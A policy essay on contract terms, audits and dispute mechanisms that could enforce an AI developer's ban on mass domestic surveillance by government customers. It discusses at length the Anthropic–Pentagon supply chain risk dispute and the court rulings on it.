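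Microsoft has since started revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and is re-examining how it manages staff with foreign security clearances. Employees can now use a dedicated channel to report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. This channel may prove the most valuable of these changes, because people with inside knowledge exposed the Israeli case.

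### What a contract could copy from Section 702

American intelligence agencies already work under a system for catching improper searches, so an agency can't very well claim that logs and audits are impossible. That system has exposed serious abuses, including the FBI's searches for protesters and campaign donors. A contract could copy much of it:

| Check on Section 702 data | Version for a contract |
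|---|---|
| An FBI agent writes down a reason before searching for an American | The user writes a reason before the model singles out a protected person |
| The FBI's systems log each US-person query | The customer logs every task, whether or not the law calls it a query |
| The Justice Department reviews each FBI search for an American within 180 days | A cleared outside auditor reviews the largest tasks and a sample of the rest every three months |
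| The NSA reports certain targeting mistakes within five business days | The customer reports breaches to the developer within the same time |
| The government publishes yearly totals of the FBI's search terms | The customer reports how many people the model assessed |

Uses of the FBI's old participants filter left no record while the FBI didn't count them as queries. The contract should therefore cover every task, and the auditor should also sample tasks that the customer says involve no protected persons.

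A random sample of tasks will probably reveal widespread carelessness but miss rare violations. If 1% of tasks break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten in a million do, the chance is 0.3%. The auditor should therefore also sort the log by how many people each task assessed and review the largest tasks first. A task that ranked 100,000 Americans would then be hard to overlook.

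The Justice Department can demand the files behind a search, but it belongs to the same executive branch as the FBI. An outside auditor would be more independent and would have only the access that the contract provides. The terms might read:

> The customer must log every task it gives the model, including the instruction, the user, the office that requested the task, the source and legal basis of the data, the number of people the model assessed and any exception the customer relies on. Before the model singles out a protected person, the user must record the reason. The customer must keep the log for five years and may use it only to check compliance. An auditor who has the necessary clearances and whom both parties accept may read any entry and the files behind it. The auditor must tell the developer how many breaches it found, how many people they affected and which parts of the ban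 they broke, even if the details are secret. The customer must report any breach it finds within five business days.

Producing the 300 summaries would create an entry with a number and either a reason or a blank where the reason should be. If the NSA had an army command run the task, the command would have to name the NSA or lie about the NSA's role. The auditor could open the 40 pages of emails and check whether they were Viktor's.

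An agency willing to falsify its records could still evade these terms for a while, though more people would have to take part in the lie, and one of them might report it. The auditor also couldn't trace a translation from the developer's service into another company's model unless that company's contract had similar terms.

The log would also be sensitive, because it would amount to a searchable list of everyone the agency had asked about, with reasons. The clause therefore limits the log's use to checking compliance. An agency that used it to find out which Americans its analysts had asked about would be breaking the ban.

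## What happens when the government customer disagrees, and who should decide?

Suppose the auditor finds the 300 summaries in the log. The developer tells the agency that the summaries breach the ban, and the agency replies that reading its own files isn't surveillance. Someone has to settle the dispute, and the agency will probably want to keep using the model in the meantime. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed at an earlier stage, over whether their contract should contain such a ban at all. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain, and two courts then reached opposite results.

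### How the talks broke down

Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024 as a subcontractor of Palantir, a data analytics company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the next two years. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude under special terms for government customers, which limited its use in lethal autonomous weapons and in watching Americans on a mass scale. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to drop every restriction except those two.

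Two events in January 2026 made a deal harder. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department, directed it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. American forces also captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

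Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. The Department threatened to drop Claude and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He refused on 26 February, but promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

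The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", a statement that Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* examines. Read literally, Hegseth's statement would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its adverts. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered its removal within 180 days.

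The two sides may not have disagreed about mass surveillance in principle. Nazzaro reports that Michael told the publication Pirate Wires it was "crazy" to paint the Pentagon as wanting domestic surveillance. But Wittes reasoned that, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, Anthropic must have been trying to rule out some lawful surveillance. Both sides could therefore oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether Claude may read a data broker's file on a whole city.

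The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) begins by saying that Anthropic refused to relax its prohibition on "domestic surveillance". This leaves out the word "mass" and so describes a much broader ban than the one Amodei publicly defended.

### The ruling in California

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies to military purchasing and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin heard the case under that statute in San Francisco. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across the government and covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a product. Challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

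Lin provisionally blocked the label on 26 March (Law360, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*, 2026), calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in her final decision, on 27 August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements without giving it proper notice or a chance to respond. She also found that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms was not the kind of sabotage § 3252 was meant to prevent.

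Lin's findings about the technology also helped Anthropic. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, and it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

Her order cancelled the § 3252 label and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which she called a "secondary boycott". But it left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic hadn't asked her to prevent. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority.

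### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Under the 2018 law, a product poses a supply chain risk if someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function, among other things. The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's openly stated restriction can count as manipulation.

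Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it can. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the judges' reading. On that reading, to "manipulate" something is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" is to decline to allow. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

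The D.C. Circuit majority relied heavily on the restrictions that Anthropic admitted it trains into Claude. The court noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing tasks that government users requested. The Maduro episode had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch, and that once Claude runs on a classified system the company can't access, alter or shut it down. The majority thought this missed the problem. It wrote that the Department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so the Department will need new versions, and Anthropic trains each one.

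The law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic thought he should have considered a narrower response. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of studying every use of Claude by every contractor. It also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company had presented its arguments afterwards and Hegseth had rejected them on 3 June.

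Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the standard rule that a word in a list takes some of its meaning from its neighbours. She thought "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", meant something subversive and deceptive. She didn't think Congress had intended to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

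Henderson's reading seems better to me, mainly because the majority's covers so much ordinary software. If a mapping program's licence allows 500 users and the program locks out the 501st, then under the majority's reading its maker has "controlled" the product so as to "deny" its function. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the program was necessary for national security, but the courts defer a great deal to such findings. The phrase "any person" does support the majority, though, and its worry about new versions was reasonable, because a customer that has tested one version of Claude knows rather little about what the next one will refuse.

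### Where the case stands

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower § 3252. They are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic's speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had made the two determinations under review on the same day.

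In practice, a military contractor can use Claude for unrelated business but not for its work on the Department's systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and mentioned no settlement.

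Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning, each task that a developer blocks with a trained refusal or a classifier to enforce its ban is evidence of a supply chain risk. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan had said that the Pentagon didn't mind what models refused, but the Department's lawyers then successfully relied on refusals. OpenAI controls and updates the classifiers on its Pentagon service, so a later Secretary could make a similar argument about OpenAI, even though the current one agreed to the arrangement.

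### Who interprets the contract, and does the work stop?

Neither court decided what "mass surveillance" means, because neither case depended on it. Wittes had warned Anthropic that it would have to explain its position to judges much more precisely than it had in public. Instead, the Pentagon used the term's uncertain meaning as a reason for the exclusion. A vague ban lets a developer decide hard cases later, but after this ruling it may be more dangerous to the developer than a strict one.

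The usual rules for government contracts favour the customer. Under the standard terms for federal purchases, a government contracting officer decides a dispute first. The contractor can appeal to a board or a court, but generally has to keep working in the meantime. The government can also end most contracts whenever it likes, while the contractor usually can't. Some Pentagon AI projects instead use a type of agreement called an "other transaction", which lets the parties negotiate many of these terms.

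A developer that wins in court may not get much. When the government breaks a contract, courts can award money but rarely order the government to keep its side, and the developer loses very little money when an agency summarises Dana's email. Dana suffers the harm, but she isn't a party to the contract and will probably never hear about it.

Secrecy could end the case before a court decides the facts. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy disputed the cancellation of a stealth aircraft contract. The companies' main defence depended on military secrets that the courts couldn't examine. The Supreme Court refused to help either side and let each keep the money it already had. A similar result would favour an agency that had already produced its 300 summaries.

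A contract can deal with most of this in advance:

> If the developer asks whether a use complies with the ban, the customer must answer in writing within five business days. A question alone does not suspend any use. If the developer then gives notice that it considers the use a breach, the customer must pause that use until a neutral reviewer has decided, but may continue all other uses. The customer may continue a disputed use that concerns named people if a senior official certifies that pausing it would endanger life. The reviewer must hold the necessary clearances, apply this contract's definitions, give neither party's interpretation special weight, and decide within fifteen business days. The customer may keep using its current version of the model for twelve months after the developer releases a new one.

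The second sentence responds to the Maduro episode, in which a company's question apparently made the Pentagon doubt its software. The last sentence gives the Pentagon time to test a new version before relying on it.

The clause pauses only the disputed use because delay does much more harm in some cases than in others. An agency can wait three weeks to rank 100,000 Americans by how suspicious they look, but it can't wait that long to find a kidnapped engineer. An argument over the ranking is also no reason to stop translating Viktor's email. On a classified system, the developer may be unable to pause anything itself. In that case the customer has to pause the disputed use, and the auditor can check the log afterwards.

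An agency could fairly object that a developer might keep the agency's analysts idle by sending many weak notices. To discourage this, the contract could make the developer pay for each review it loses and bar it from raising the same point again.

### Remedies short of ending the contract

OpenAI says it could end its contract with the Pentagon if the Pentagon violated its terms. Termination is a crude remedy because it would stop every permitted use along with the forbidden one, so the developer would hesitate to end the contract over a single prohibited search. The prospect may not worry the Pentagon much either, since it reached its deal with OpenAI within hours of its talks with Anthropic collapsing.

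A contract could match the remedy to the breach:

| What the reviewer finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| One analyst ignored the rules | The agency suspends the analyst's access and deletes the summaries, including copies it has shared |
| An office often runs searches without recording reasons | A lawyer must approve the office's searches, and the auditor reads all of them for three months |
| The agency keeps using an interpretation that the reviewer rejected | The agency loses access for that type of task, and the developer informs the agency's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees |
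| The agency falsified its log | The developer may end the contract |

The developer should get in writing the right to inform the committees, because a cleared employee who reports a secret programme to the wrong person can go to prison. The committees can then question the agency and cut its funding, neither of which a developer can do.

No contract can reliably protect the developer from being labeled a supply chain risk again, because an agency generally can't sign away its power to apply a statute. But the contract could state that the Department has reviewed a list of the model's restrictions and accepts them. That would make it harder for a Secretary to call those restrictions an unacceptable risk a year later, though he might still be able to under the majority's reading.

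### Orders to hand over users' data

A government can also demand user data from a developer without being its customer. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to help her write to her husband's surgeon, and the FBI obtains a valid warrant for her account. The developer has to hand over the conversation. Its usage policy governs what customers do with the model and isn't grounds for refusing a lawful order.

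The type of order depends on what the government wants. It usually needs a warrant for the content of an American's messages, but can often get basic account details with a subpoena that no judge has reviewed. For a foreign target like Viktor, it may be able to use a Section 702 directive. Many orders also forbid the company to tell the user about them.

The developer can still refuse informal requests, check that an order is valid, ask a court to narrow one that is too broad, and tell users unless the law forbids it. It can also keep less data, because it can't hand over what it has deleted. But it needs account histories to detect breaches of the ban, and the government could learn a great deal about innocent users from the same kind of history. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping full histories only for accounts with several credible flags.

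An order to hand over data is different from an order to analyse it. If the FBI were also a customer, the sample clause would still restrict how it used the model on Dana's conversation, because the clause covers information from any source. But the FBI could use another company's model on the file.

The law on forcing a company to do new work is less settled. A Section 702 directive can require the assistance the government needs to acquire the messages, which doesn't obviously include writing summaries of them. In 2016 the FBI got an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought it, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court ruled on it. The Pentagon raised a similar question when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its product, but it chose the supply chain label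 instead.

### Should a company have a say at all?

The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Constitution largely settles who should decide. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a president can be voted out of office. A developer also knows much less than the government about the threats the government faces. A commander who depends on five suppliers, each with its own rules, may not know which tools will work tomorrow.

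If a company may refuse government uses of its model on grounds of conscience, so may a supplier whose politics admirers of Anthropic's position dislike. That supplier's owner might forbid the government to use its model to investigate voter intimidation, or fraud by the owner's friends.

The main reply is that a company isn't governing when it refuses to sell something. Wittes thinks a company can decide which uses to sell its product for, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy another. Amodei said almost the same thing when he called the choice of contractors the Department's "prerogative". On this view, the government's arguments are good reasons to drop Claude but poor reasons to punish its maker. The reply to the objection about the unpleasant supplier is also that the government should buy from someone else.

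This reply depends on the government having another supplier. If only one company made a capable model, its refusal would work much like a law that nobody had voted for. In February 2026 the Pentagon had an alternative within hours, and governments can also run open models on their own machines, so Anthropic's refusal delayed the military and cost it some money but didn't take away a power that Congress had given it. If every leading developer adopted the same ban, the democratic objection would be much stronger.

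Accountability to voters also works only if they can find out what the government is doing. The FISC ruling of March 2026 on searches of Americans' messages is still secret. Voters don't know what those searches were, so they can't punish or reward the administration for them. The majority's argument is therefore weaker for secret surveillance than for a war that everyone can see.

Amodei also argues that the law lags behind the technology. He told CBS News that neither the courts' reading of the Fourth Amendment nor Congress's laws had caught up, and that changing this was "Congress's job" in the long run. David Bader, a computer scientist, told Nazzaro that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical. If so, the old rules could be loose because nobody could do much with the freedom they left.

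This argument is stronger for some parts of the ban than for others. A developer that requires court orders for searches of Americans in Section 702 data is overriding Congress, which has declined to require them. But Congress hasn't decided whether a model may combine bought data into profiles of everyone in a city. A company that forbids this is filling a gap, and Congress can overrule it by passing a law.

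Some groups reject both sides' claims to decide. Michael De Dora of Access Now said in a statement published by the Center for Constitutional Rights that neither Anthropic nor the Department "gets to define for themselves" what AI use is safe or lawful. He was discussing targeting in war, but the point applies at least as well to surveillance. A developer may reasonably decide what to sell, but once it has signed a contract, both it and the agency have an interest in how the terms are read.

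### Congress, the courts, an arbiter or the oversight board

Of the four, only Congress could bind every agency and supplier at once. It could also undo the D.C. Circuit's reading by amending the 2018 law so that a restriction stated openly in a contract isn't a supply chain risk. Matthew Guariglia of the EFF told Nazzaro that the Senate could take up the stalled bill on data purchases "tomorrow". The Senate has had that option since April 2024, which suggests that a developer shouldn't wait for it to act. Congress can't decide individual cases, such as whether the 300 summaries breached a particular contract.

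Courts can do that, but slowly. The Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude ran out on 2 September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. In April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over the military's AI supply during an active conflict. A dispute about surveillance would also involve secret evidence, and most judges would be reluctant to overrule an agency in such a case. Courts are more useful as a last resort, if one side ignores the reviewer.

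An outside arbiter would be faster. Before any dispute arises, the parties could appoint a panel of three people with clearances, perhaps chaired by a retired FISC judge. The main obstacle is that the government controls clearances and could withdraw one from an arbiter it disliked. The contract could name several substitutes in advance and treat a refusal to clear any of them as a reason to pause the disputed use.

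Federal law also lets an agency agree to binding arbitration only if its head has issued guidance on it after consulting the Attorney General. An agency without such guidance could agree to a non-binding opinion instead. It could still reject the opinion, but would have to give its reasons to the intelligence committees. A developer would want more than this, but officials might well be more reluctant to reject an opinion if they had to justify it to a hostile senator.

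The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board seems well suited to review disputes between an AI developer and a government customer, but Congress would probably have to change the law before the board could rule on contracts. Its current job is to review and advise on the government's counterterrorism work. It already reviews secret programmes, and no more than three of its five members may belong to one party. Its 2014 and 2023 reports criticised the intelligence agencies in detail without leaking anything important.

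The board also can't take on the work now. It needs three members for a quorum, but President Trump removed members in January 2025, and only one remained when the staff published their 2026 report on Section 702. The staff can still investigate and write reports, but the board can't vote on their findings without a quorum.

If a contract named the board as its reviewer today, the board couldn't decide any disputes because it lacks a quorum. New appointments would restore the quorum but might not make the board independent. A reviewer has to be able to tell the Pentagon that it is wrong, and the President, who commands the Pentagon, has already removed members of the board.
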